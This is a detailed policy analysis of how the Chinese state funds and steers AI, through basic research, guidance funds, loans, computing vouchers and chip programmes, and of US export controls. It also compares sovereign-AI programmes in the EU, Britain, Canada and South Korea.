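The budget and both of Xi's speeches came before that year's best-known mathematical results from AI, so they can't have been a response to those results. A conference in Shenzhen to mark 200 years since Bernhard Riemann's birth happened to open on 20 November, the day Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields Medal winner who heads a college for young mathematicians at Tsinghua University, said there that mathematics had entered a new era. He also complained that a few American companies hold the best computing resources for AI research and restrict Chinese scholars' access to some of them. *数学进入了一个新纪元* (龙, 2026) reports that he wants the Chinese government to address this and spend more on basic science. In *AI证明了黎曼猜想，丘成桐等数学家如何回应* (杨, 2026), Yau says that now is the chance to improve Chinese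 mathematics fastest, and that it will soon pass.

Liu Ruochuan, the dean of mathematics at Peking University, who had spoken at Xi's April meeting, gave more credit to the mathematician than to the AI. In a state television interview, 央视新闻's *黎曼猜想，被AI“证明”之后* (2026), he said that many people had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis with AI, and that Alpöge succeeded partly by choosing a good strategy and the right mathematical tools. *数学家借助AI证明黎曼猜想？* (韩, 2026) reports that Xu Wenqiang, a mathematician at Tsinghua, was unsure how many historic new ideas the proof contained.

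Yau and Liu point to different shortages. If Liu is right, China mainly needs people who know which problems to work on and how, and funding for basic research can pay to train them. That funding can't buy access to a model that Anthropic refuses to sell in China. Chinese models that are several months behind would be good enough for many problems, but perhaps not for those where the first lab to find a proof gets the credit.

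于 and 甄 (2026) report in *有人欢呼历史性成就，有人担忧数学将终结，“AI破解黎曼猜想”引发震动* that some people called Alpöge's announcement market hype because it came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. They also quote analysts who want humans to keep control of AI.

These reactions came from mathematicians and the press, not from ministers. In September, the science ministry had already listed mathematical theory among its priorities for 2026 to 2030, and in April Xi had put mathematics first when he listed the basic sciences. A government response to the Riemann proof would probably appear first in the March 2027 budget.

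### DeepSeek and the universities

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI success, was funded by an investment firm rather than a research grant. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and then built up the firm, High-Flyer, which used computers to choose its trades. By 2021 High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, before the United States restricted their sale to China. Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money and computers. The following year he told a Chinese interviewer that DeepSeek had no trouble with money but that the ban on advanced chips was a problem.

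The state contributed mainly by funding the universities that trained many of DeepSeek's staff. Liang hired many recent graduates of Peking, Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities, and some worked for DeepSeek while they were still studying. Yuan Jingyang, a doctoral student at Peking University, was first author on a DeepSeek paper about a way for language models to handle long texts with less computation. The paper won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

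Basic research spending supports the laboratories where doctoral students learn to do research, but other budgets pay for most undergraduate teaching. A government that wanted more companies like DeepSeek might therefore gain as much from good university teaching as from larger research grants.

Z.ai has a more direct connection to public research. Its founders came from a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua and started the company in 2019 to develop the laboratory's work. Tsinghua produced as many notable models in 2025 as DeepSeek did.

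Neither China's case nor Canada's shows that extra spending on basic research causes AI breakthroughs. China became the second-largest source of notable models while spending half as large a share of its R&D money on basic research as the United States. Canada's support for Geoffrey Hinton's group is better evidence that such spending can help. It cost very little compared with China's budget, but the funders backed researchers whom most of the field ignored and waited eight years for the ImageNet result.

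### Paper counts and political direction

For years, Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for papers in prominent journals. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu found in 2017 that the average payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* had reached about $44,000 in 2016, several times a typical professor's annual salary. The bonuses gave researchers a reason not to spend five years on a question that might produce nothing. In 2020 the government told institutions to stop paying them.

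Personal connections were another complaint. In 2010 Yigong Shi and Yi Rao, then deans at Tsinghua and Peking universities, wrote in *Science* that winning a very large grant depended less on good research than on friendly relations with officials and a few powerful experts. Xi's attack on cliques 16 years later suggests that the problem persisted. His call to tolerate failure repeated a point from his 2024 *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, which praised an environment that does so. In July 2026 he admitted that research evaluation still had many problems and that scientists had wasted some money or spent it on duplicate work.

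Defenders of the system can point out that China's share of the most-cited AI papers rose while these problems lasted. Dmytro Filchenko of the data company Clarivate told Times Higher Education that Chinese research across all fields now has about as much citation impact as American research. But papers in popular fields tend to attract more citations, and researchers in a large country have many compatriots who can cite them.

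Political direction of research is harder to fix because Xi wants more of it. In July he called for stronger central Party leadership of science. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, expects funding to follow national strategic goals closely. If officials had asked AI experts in 2004 which methods to fund, most would probably have said little about neural networks.

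Scientists can still make discoveries when the state directs research. When the Pentagon funded early AI research, it often left scientists free to choose their methods. If it turned down a proposal, American researchers could also try another agency, a private foundation or a company.

China also has some of this variety. Local governments provided 66.1% of government spending on science in 2025, so a scientist whom the central government turns down might find support in Shanghai or Hefei. In his July speech, Xi told local governments not to chase the same fashionable fields, which would protect that variety, but he also asked the central government to steer local research money towards national strategic needs, which would reduce it.

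## China's industrial policy for AI

Basic research can take decades to help an industry. To build up AI companies sooner, the Chinese state also invests in them, lends to them, pays part of their computing bills and supports domestic chip makers. The central government sets the priorities, but cities make many of the investments and compete to attract companies.

### AI+ and the five-year plan

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. Such plans once set production quotas, but officials and state banks now use them as a guide to what the leadership wants. The new plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Policymakers also seem more confident. Meicen Sun, an information scientist quoted in MIT FutureTech's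 *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), says that five years ago they mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

The plan builds on AI+, a programme the government launched in August 2025 to get AI into factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and public offices. Its targets are for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers care more about this kind of adoption than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Chan (2026) also points out in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese labs are short of chips and money, so it is hard to tell how much of this priority is preference and how much is necessity.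 The difference from American labs is one of emphasis, since the government proposes in the plan to "explore" AGI, and DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building it.

Rankings of models are a poor way to judge the policy if its goal is widespread use. A hospital that reads scans well with a year-old model counts as a success for AI+. Driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones, according to the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who credits Chinese regulators with opening test zones and writing liability rules early. But companies can easily exaggerate how much AI they use, for example by relabeling an old scheduling program as AI. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025), a study of Chinese companies, warns that their AI disclosures partly reflect a wish to fit in with government policy.

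The government also wants companies to have more say in research. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University told DigiChina that state universities and institutes make a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that Chinese companies often fail to use those breakthroughs. Under the plan, companies will help choose major national projects. Leading companies that work on state-funded projects will have more freedom to choose their methods, their partners and how they spend the money. Officials made a similar promise in 2021, and Murphy takes the repetition as an admission that the problem has got worse. The plan leaves out practical details, such as who would own an invention a company develops from a university's work.

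The main ways of paying for all this put different people in charge.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds | Governments, state-owned companies and state banks | Government agencies and fund managers |
| Technology loans | Mostly state-controlled banks | Banks, under official guidance |
| Share listings | Stock market investors | Regulators, exchanges and investors |
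| Computing vouchers | Mainly city governments | City officials |
| National chip funds | The finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies | Fund managers, under ministry supervision |

### Guidance funds

A typical guidance fund starts with a city's tax revenue or the proceeds of land sales. State-owned companies and banks add money, and a government agency keeps a veto over investments. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) identifies 1,863 such funds, which had invested $912 billion across all industries by mid-2023. Nearly three quarters of the money went through other funds before it reached a company, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers of ownership.

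AI firms received 23% of the total, or about $210 billion, compared with the $184 billion that Stanford HAI cites. The label "AI firm" is loose, because it fits 1.4 million companies in China's official register. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, wrongly describes all 1.4 million as recipients, when only 45,419 companies of any kind received money.

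State funds invested in AI firms that had produced less software than the firms private investors chose. After the investment, the state-backed firms' software output grew faster, rising about 500% by 2023, but they still produced less in total. The same increase in output is a larger percentage for a firm that starts small. A firm that goes from two products to twelve grows by 500%, while one that goes from ten to forty grows by 300%. Beraja and colleagues also found that state-backed firms grew faster than similar firms without state investment, but officials may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway.

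Private and state funds both invested in 4,115 AI firms, and the state invested first in 71% of them. Beraja and colleagues think that private investors treat an official's choice of a company as a sign that the company suits government policy. This would explain why private investment was more likely to follow when a state fund invested in a company directly than when it invested through another fund. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), which covers the years before 2019, raises a less favourable possibility that is also consistent with the 71% figure, which is that plentiful state money pushes expert private investors out of the early rounds, so they invest later.

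Until 2014, many Chinese cities attracted companies with subsidies. The legislature then tightened the rules on local budgets and borrowing, and cities turned to investment funds instead. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, compared cities that had relied heavily on subsidies with cities that had not. The first group moved further towards state venture capital. Fewer companies started there, but the new ones were larger, local patents and citations increased, and private investment rose, including in early rounds. This is evidence against the idea that state funds simply drive private investors away.

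It is weaker evidence that the funds caused the improvement in patents. The same law cut subsidies, which may have been keeping bad companies in business. Cheng and colleagues measure the quality of new companies by their registered capital, but from 2014 most founders could register a large sum without paying it in straight away. Their results also cover every industry, so they provide little evidence about AI labs in particular.

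Guidance funds have other weaknesses. Many have to invest locally, so a city may back the best chip designer in town even when there is a much better one elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment in which companies often resisted state-linked investors because they expected interference in management. Cities also have less to invest. Their income from land sales fell by more than 40% between 2021 and 2024, and the Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan* lists local government debt among the risks officials need to reduce. Governments set up about 238 local funds a year from 2013 to 2018, but only about 115 a year after that.

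The central government has started a $138 billion national venture fund. It invests mainly in very young companies and limits each investment to 50 million yuan (about $7 million). An investment of that size could help a robotics start-up through its first two years but would make little difference to a lab training a frontier model.

### Bank loans and share listings

Bank loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan (about $540 billion) by the end of 2025. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reported in March that some large banks wanted to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%. Loans are a poor fit for a young AI lab, which, unlike a company with a factory and steady orders, may have no profits for years and little that a bank could sell if it failed. The bank also earns only interest if the lab succeeds.

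Stock market listings give companies money they don't have to repay. Since late 2025, several Chinese AI chip designers, including Moore Threads and Biren, have sold shares to the public, as have the model developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai raised about $560 million in Hong Kong in January 2026, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised in November. The state influences which companies can list, but investors set the price, so officials can see how outsiders value the companies they have supported.

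### Idle data centres and computing vouchers

In 2023 and 2024 local governments rushed to build AI data centres, often to meet official targets, without checking whether the local grid could power them or anyone wanted to use them. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese news outlets' reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. That summer Reuters reported that many centres were running at 20% to 30% of capacity. These are industry estimates, and demand has probably grown since.

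China had idle data centres while its best labs were short of computing power because many of the centres were unsuited to training frontier models. Such training takes thousands of similar chips with very fast connections between them. Many local centres had a few hundred chips, or a mixture of types, or were far from their customers, and joining ten of them together would not produce one good training site.

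The government's answer is a national computing network that sends work to data centres with spare capacity. This should work for jobs that a single centre can handle, such as answering bank customers' questions. Under the new plan, the government also takes back more control over where local officials can build. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the government also wants organisations to replace their own small server rooms with capacity rented from large cloud companies such as Alibaba. She cites cloud utilisation rates of about 28% in China and 60% in the United States, which seem to measure how much organisations rely on cloud services rather than how busy the machines are.

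For small companies, many cities issue computing vouchers, which pay part of the bill for rented machines. In 2024 Hangzhou offered up to 250 million yuan (about $37 million) of them a year. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to The Business Times. At that price, Hangzhou's whole budget would pay for

37,000,000 ÷ (7.19 × 8,760) ≈ 590 chips

running for a year. Shared among hundreds of start-ups, that is useful help with testing and running small models. Companies that want to train large ones have to find the money elsewhere.

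### Chips under export controls

China has tried to build a chip industry for decades, and since 2014 it has put about 690 billion yuan into three national chip funds. Some local projects failed. Wuhan Hongxin, a company backed by local government, promised a 128 billion yuan plant in 2017 and had collapsed by 2021 without selling a chip.

American export controls made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips. In 2025 Chinese suppliers had nearly 41%, and Huawei made about half of those sales, according to figures Chan cites. Washington had banned sales of Nvidia's best products, and the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one that was still allowed. The change in market share therefore does not mean that Chinese chips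 had become nearly as good as Nvidia's.

China now has more trouble manufacturing chips than designing them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese factories can't buy them. Instead, they use older machines that print each layer in several passes, which increases the chance of ruining the chip. Chan says the factories still hope to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. Several provinces have responded by cutting power bills for data centres that use Chinese chips.

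Using Chinese chips also slows the labs down. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had followed official encouragement to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. A lab that cares only about its next model would buy from Nvidia whenever it could. The government has good reason to want labs to use Huawei's chips instead, because the chips will improve faster if demanding customers use them and report problems.

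Many Chinese labs avoided this choice by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, says companies should not be able to get round limits on buying chips by using chips remotely. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Suppliers also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

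Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

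in one data centre or a linked group. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, nearly three times the limit. A data centre can therefore still rent a few hundred chips to Chinese customers without a licence, but a training run like DeepSeek's would need one.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Moonshot forecast slower releases for the worst case, in which it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had hoped to release its delayed model GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the restrictions could push it into 2027. Data centres elsewhere in Asia had already begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

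Export controls therefore slow Chinese labs now and guarantee Chinese chip makers a large market that they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. Chan expects the controls to hold back Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps speed up Chinese chip-making later.

### How Hangzhou competes

The leaders of a Chinese city have a better chance of promotion if the local economy grows, and a successful technology company brings jobs, tax revenue and prestige. So cities offer companies investment, cheap offices, computing vouchers and housing for their staff. Hangzhou, a city of about 12 million people south-west of Shanghai, has planned a group of investment funds worth 300 billion yuan.

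In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou put more than one billion yuan into Z.ai. Within three weeks the company had also taken 500 million yuan from Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. It promised to serve businesses in the Hangzhou region but kept its headquarters in Beijing. Competition between cities can give a lab several public investors without making it move. This competition can also waste money if each city pays for a similar local office.

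The founders of Hangzhou's best-known AI companies already lived in the city and were not attracted by bids like these. Jack Ma, a local English teacher, started Alibaba there in 1999, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, stayed after studying at Zhejiang University. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, official media in neighbouring Jiangsu province asked why Nanjing, which has more leading universities than Hangzhou, had produced nothing similar. Alibaba is one likely reason, because it had spent two decades training engineers in Hangzhou and had made some of them rich enough to invest in start-ups. Hangzhou's government also helped by providing offices and funds, though Nanjing's government had the same resources.

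The other leading labs also grew up where their founders had studied or worked. Z.ai and Moonshot are near Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Tencent's founders went to university in Shenzhen. Cities help their own companies to stay, and China has many strong universities and large internet companies in different places. These factors explain the labs' spread across cities better than the household registration system, which ties many public services to a person's home town and makes it harder for some people to move. That system probably matters little for AI researchers, since most large cities readily register graduates.

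State funds are more evenly spread across China than private funds and invest more in poorer inland provinces. Yet among the 20 organisations with the largest number of notable AI models in 2025, every Chinese one was in Beijing or a rich city on or near the coast. State funds may have helped inland firms use AI or build simpler products, but they have not created a frontier lab inland.

### Do private firms use state research?

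Critics of China's industrial policy often say that its universities and state-owned companies file worthless patents to meet targets. Fang and colleagues tested this by looking at which AI patents private companies cite. For each type of owner they calculated

index = share of citations to that type ÷ that type's share of all patents

and then scaled the three results to add up to 1. A private company with no preference would score 0.333 for each type.

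| Owner of the cited patent | Index for private Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| Other private firms | 0.467 |
| State-owned companies | 0.321 |
| Universities and research institutes | 0.212 |

Private firms prefer each other's patents, citing them about 1.5 times as readily as those of state-owned companies and 2.2 times as readily as those of universities and institutes. Fang and colleagues conclude that private firms are more likely to build on state inventions than on each other's, because the figures for the two state groups add up to 0.533, compared with 0.467 for private firms. But this compares two groups with one. If private firms had no preference, the two state groups would together score 0.667 and private firms 0.333.

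The figures are still evidence against the harshest critics, since private firms would be unlikely to cite state-owned companies' patents at nearly the neutral rate if those patents were worthless. Private firms also rely on them slightly more in AI than in other fields. University research seems less well connected to business. American companies cite a university's AI patent about 90% as readily as another company's, while private Chinese firms cite one only about 45% as readily as another private firm's. This fits Murphy's complaint that Chinese companies make too little use of public research.

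Fang and colleagues also found that investors valued the AI patents of listed Chinese companies more highly than the companies' other patents. This suggests the AI patents have some value, although a patent that helps a company win subsidies would also raise its share price.

### Did the state build the industry?

The case that state support helped is strongest for chips and older kinds of AI. No private investor would have supported Chinese chip factories through so many years of losses. Chinese police forces bought large amounts of facial recognition software, and Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in 2023 that companies whose police contracts gave them more data later produced more software for commercial customers. Police contracts helped build companies such as SenseTime, where the founder of MiniMax once worked.

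Official planning contributed less to China's leading language models. Liang's investment firm funded DeepSeek. Alibaba funded Qwen after regulators had stopped its affiliate Ant Group from listing in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021. The government was probably not trying to help its best AI companies with these actions.

Some company spending on AI is also state-controlled. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) cites a forecast that Chinese technology and telecoms companies would spend 490 billion yuan on AI in 2025, up from about 310 billion the year before. The total includes Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the three big telecoms operators, which the state controls.

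It seems that private companies built most of China's frontier models, using engineers trained at state universities, while the state did most to build the chip industry. Z.ai falls in between, since it grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory and has taken money from private investors and several cities. The American rule on remote access could make private labs depend more on the state. A lab that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia will need more Huawei chips and more capacity in Chinese data centres, and officials will have more influence over who gets these.

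## Responses in Europe, Canada, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

Countries in these regions have fewer AI researchers than China and no internet companies the size of Alibaba. Their governments have mainly funded computers for public use, research institutes, domestically trained models and partnerships with American companies. By December 2026 none of these programmes had produced a frontier lab, though several had paid for useful computers and competent models.

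Governments increasingly describe this spending as sovereign AI, meaning AI models or computing power that a country controls itself. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index uses a broader definition that also covers data, applications and skilled people, so almost any technology policy could count.

| Programme | Money announced | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion, including €1 billion of firm EU money | Bidding still open |
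| Britain's AI Research Resource | £300 million in 2023 | Two main computers in use |
| Canada's national AI strategy | C$125 million in 2017, up to C$443.8 million more in 2021 | Three institutes and more than 100 research chairs |
| RAISE, a shared European research body | €107 million | Pilot began in November 2025 |
| South Korea's model competition | About 530 billion won ($395 million) | Three teams left |
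| South Korea's frontier programme | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) | Due to start in March 2027 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) | Cheap chip rental and several Indian models |

### Europe's AI factories

An AI factory is a support centre attached to a public supercomputer. A start-up that needs 50 chips for a month can apply for time on the machine and get free help from the centre's staff. The EU and its partner countries run the scheme through a joint body, EuroHPC JU. In July 2026 it oversaw 19 factories and 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The European Commission puts public investment in these factories and the supercomputers behind them at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027.

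The factories differ greatly in size. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, while Luxembourg's machine is to have at least 2,100. Stanford HAI reports that the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, compared with 41 in North America and 85 in China. Each machine counts once regardless of its size, and the figures exclude private machines, which make up most of the world's AI computing power.

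In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) compared the sites of the first 13 AI factories with data on patents, scientific papers, start-up investment and job vacancies. Most of the sites were far from Europe's main centres of AI research, and the host regions rarely worked together. Only the Swedish and Finnish sites had electricity prices comparable to those in the United States and China.

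Distance from the main centres matters little to someone who only wants to run a program on a remote machine. It is a bigger problem for the Commission's other aim, that each factory bring computers, data and skilled people together in one "ecosystem".

The EU's auditors had already criticised how the Commission managed its AI spending. Science Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the EU spent €600 million less on AI than planned because its research programme was late to start in 2021. The Commission also had no accurate overview of the AI projects it was funding.

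### The gigafactory tender

In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed up to five much larger sites, called gigafactories, for training frontier models, with €20 billion of support. By the time the tender opened on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown to seven sites and €30 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives 100,000 as the minimum for every site, but that minimum applies only to the three larger ones.

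Most of the €30 billion is a hope. Private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion, and the EU and national governments €10 billion. EU support is limited to €500 million per site in one category and €1 billion in the other, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). If the lower limit applies to the four smaller sites, the EU's share in billions of euros is

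4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5

and national governments would match it. But the EU has committed only €1 billion so far. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Together with the matching national money, the firm public commitment is about €2 billion, or 7% of the headline figure. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) treats the whole €10 billion as the EU's own investment.

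Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that governments will promise to buy time on the finished machines instead of paying for construction. The EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must buy at least as much. For a site with €3 billion of equipment, the EU would buy up to €510 million of computing time. The private owners must raise the money to build the site first, but they can show lenders a guaranteed customer.

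This protects taxpayers if a site never opens. It also requires companies to be confident of finding other customers, and they have been slow to bid. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in 2025, but it had received no bids three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November 2026, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so this alone does not show that they had lost interest. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one group that includes Nokia and the Swedish telecoms company Telia. Spain's government has formed another with Telefónica and the bank Santander.

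Governments were late too. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for one of the two categories in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures. The other category's deadline has been extended twice and is now 30 December 2026. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. The winners would then have 18 months to start operating, so the first gigafactory is unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

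### Who would use the gigafactories

A large American data centre usually has one main customer, such as OpenAI, that needs tens of thousands of chips at once. *Built for Purpose* (Sieker, 2025) counted 36 models that developers had trained by October 2025 with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a common threshold for a very large model. American labs had trained 28 of them and Chinese labs six. Mistral, the only European lab on the list, had trained two, and it cannot fill seven gigafactories on its own.

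Sieker recommends serving many smaller customers instead, such as a hospital group or a car parts maker. These customers would need technical help as well as chips, and could otherwise rent from a private cloud company. Julia Hess, who worked on the same study, told Science Business that the original goal of training frontier models "was never very realistic". Europe has since gained at least one more well-funded lab, which Yann LeCun started in Paris after leaving Meta.

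The tender allows a gigafactory to spread its chips over several countries. According to Sieker, the first and longest stage of training usually needs thousands of chips on one site, while later stages and answering users' questions can be split across several sites. A gigafactory split between three countries could therefore serve many European businesses well but be a poor place to train a frontier model.

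Bidders can also sign up large foreign cloud companies as their first big customers. Open Future found that the services these companies run on the site "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Amazon or Microsoft could become a main tenant of a site that the EU is supporting to reduce its dependence on them. Bidders must have a plan to bring in more European customers over time.

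### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain began with the smaller aim of giving university researchers enough computing power to do serious AI work. An independent review in March 2023 recommended buying about 3,000 AI chips. By November the government had promised £300 million for an AI Research Resource. Most of it went on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. The other main machine, Dawn in Cambridge, has about 1,000 Intel chips.

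The programme succeeded by the review's standard, since Isambard-AI alone has nearly twice the recommended number of chips. But xAI's site in Memphis had about 200,000 chips by then, 37 times as many as Isambard-AI. A researcher in Bristol can study how models behave or train a medium-sized one, but can't train one that could compete with Grok.

Britain's plans for public computing have changed repeatedly. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of projects that its predecessor had announced but not funded: £500 million for the AI Research Resource and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Five months later it promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, and in June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. A university that had hired staff to use the new machines would have had good reason to distrust the announcements.

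Britain awarded $1.6 billion in public contracts for AI from 2013 to 2024, the most in Europe, according to Stanford HAI. Germany came second with $505 million, and the European total was $3.7 billion. These figures cover contracts, so they probably leave out most research grants.

### Canada's institutes

Canada tried to build on its existing research. In 2017 its government gave C$125 million over five years to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had supported Geoffrey Hinton's network of researchers when few others would. The money paid for research chairs and three institutes: the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton. Vector was new, while Mila and Amii grew out of existing university groups. The main aim was to keep professors from leaving and to train more students.

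As a research policy, it worked well for what it cost. Yoshua Bengio stayed in Montreal, and the institutes recruited strong researchers from abroad. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Samsung all opened or expanded AI laboratories in Canadian cities around that time. DeepMind chose Edmonton for its first laboratory outside Britain to work with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of methods that let programs learn by trial and error.

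Much of the profit went outside Canada. Jim Hinton, a Canadian patent lawyer, has estimated that foreign companies own about three quarters of the patents that researchers at Vector and Mila have produced, partly because many professors also worked part-time for companies such as Google and Uber, which owned what they invented there. The figure therefore includes work that the companies paid for, and it overstates how much publicly funded research Canada gave away.

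Patents played only a small part, because the Toronto and Montreal groups published their most valuable ideas. The largest internet companies could earn the most from those ideas. Canada had no such company, and stricter patent rules would not have created one.

Canada's attempts to grow its own AI companies had mixed results. Bengio helped found Element AI in Montreal in 2016. It raised about US$257 million but struggled to turn research into products, and ServiceNow, a Californian software company, bought it in 2020 for a reported US$230 million. DeepMind closed its Edmonton laboratory in 2023. The main success is Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models for businesses. One of its founders, Aidan Gomez, helped write the transformer paper as an intern at Google and then returned to Canada.

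Canada did gain from the foreign laboratories, which paid good salaries, trained people and paid some tax. Those gains last only as long as the owner keeps the laboratory there, as people in Edmonton found.

From 2024 the Canadian government spent more on computers and companies, with a C$2 billion plan for AI computing. It promised Cohere, a Canadian lab, up to C$240 million towards computing power in a new domestic data centre. The American company CoreWeave was to build and run the centre with American chips. The subsidy keeps Cohere in Canada, but much of the money goes to foreign suppliers.

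### A CERN for AI

Some European scientists want a single large AI laboratory like CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. CERN works because its members share a particle accelerator that no European country could afford alone. They pay according to their national income, and the results are public. Such a laboratory could in principle put enough chips and researchers in one place to train frontier AI models.

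The EU has started a much looser project called RAISE (the Resource for AI Science in Europe), a "virtual" institute that links existing laboratories and helps scientists in other fields use AI. The Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025 with €107 million. By comparison, CERN's members pay it more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

Governments can agree on a network more easily because they don't have to decide which country gets the laboratory. A network also suits researchers who want to use AI without moving, such as a chemist in Porto. But its researchers remain in dozens of cities, so it lacks the main advantage of CERN and the Bay Area, where researchers work close together.

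The members of a true CERN for AI would have to decide whether to publish its frontier models, which would have both military and commercial uses. If they did, American and Chinese companies could use the models too. CERN doesn't have this problem with a discovery like the Higgs boson, which has no direct military or commercial use.

### South Korea's model competition

South Korea has gone furthest in subsidizing companies to train national models. In June 2025 it launched a competition to build models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Officials chose five teams, lent them chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages.

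The competition only partly explains South Korea's five notable models of 2025, which put it third behind the United States and China. LG AI Research, part of the electronics group LG, made four of them. It had been training its EXAONE models since 2021 and presented EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, before the government had chosen its teams.

In January 2026 officials eliminated Naver, the country's leading search company, under the contest's rules because its model relied on a component from Alibaba's Qwen. They then added the start-up Motif Technologies, but eliminated it in August and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

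Motif scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 to Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Motif filed an objection and asked to see the detailed marks.

The scoring system shows how the leader could lose. Tests counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' opinions for 35 and users' opinions for 25, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. The Artificial Analysis index was worth 25 of the 40 test points. If officials converted the scores in proportion, Motif's lead over LG was worth

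(47 − 31) ÷ 100 × 25 = 4 points

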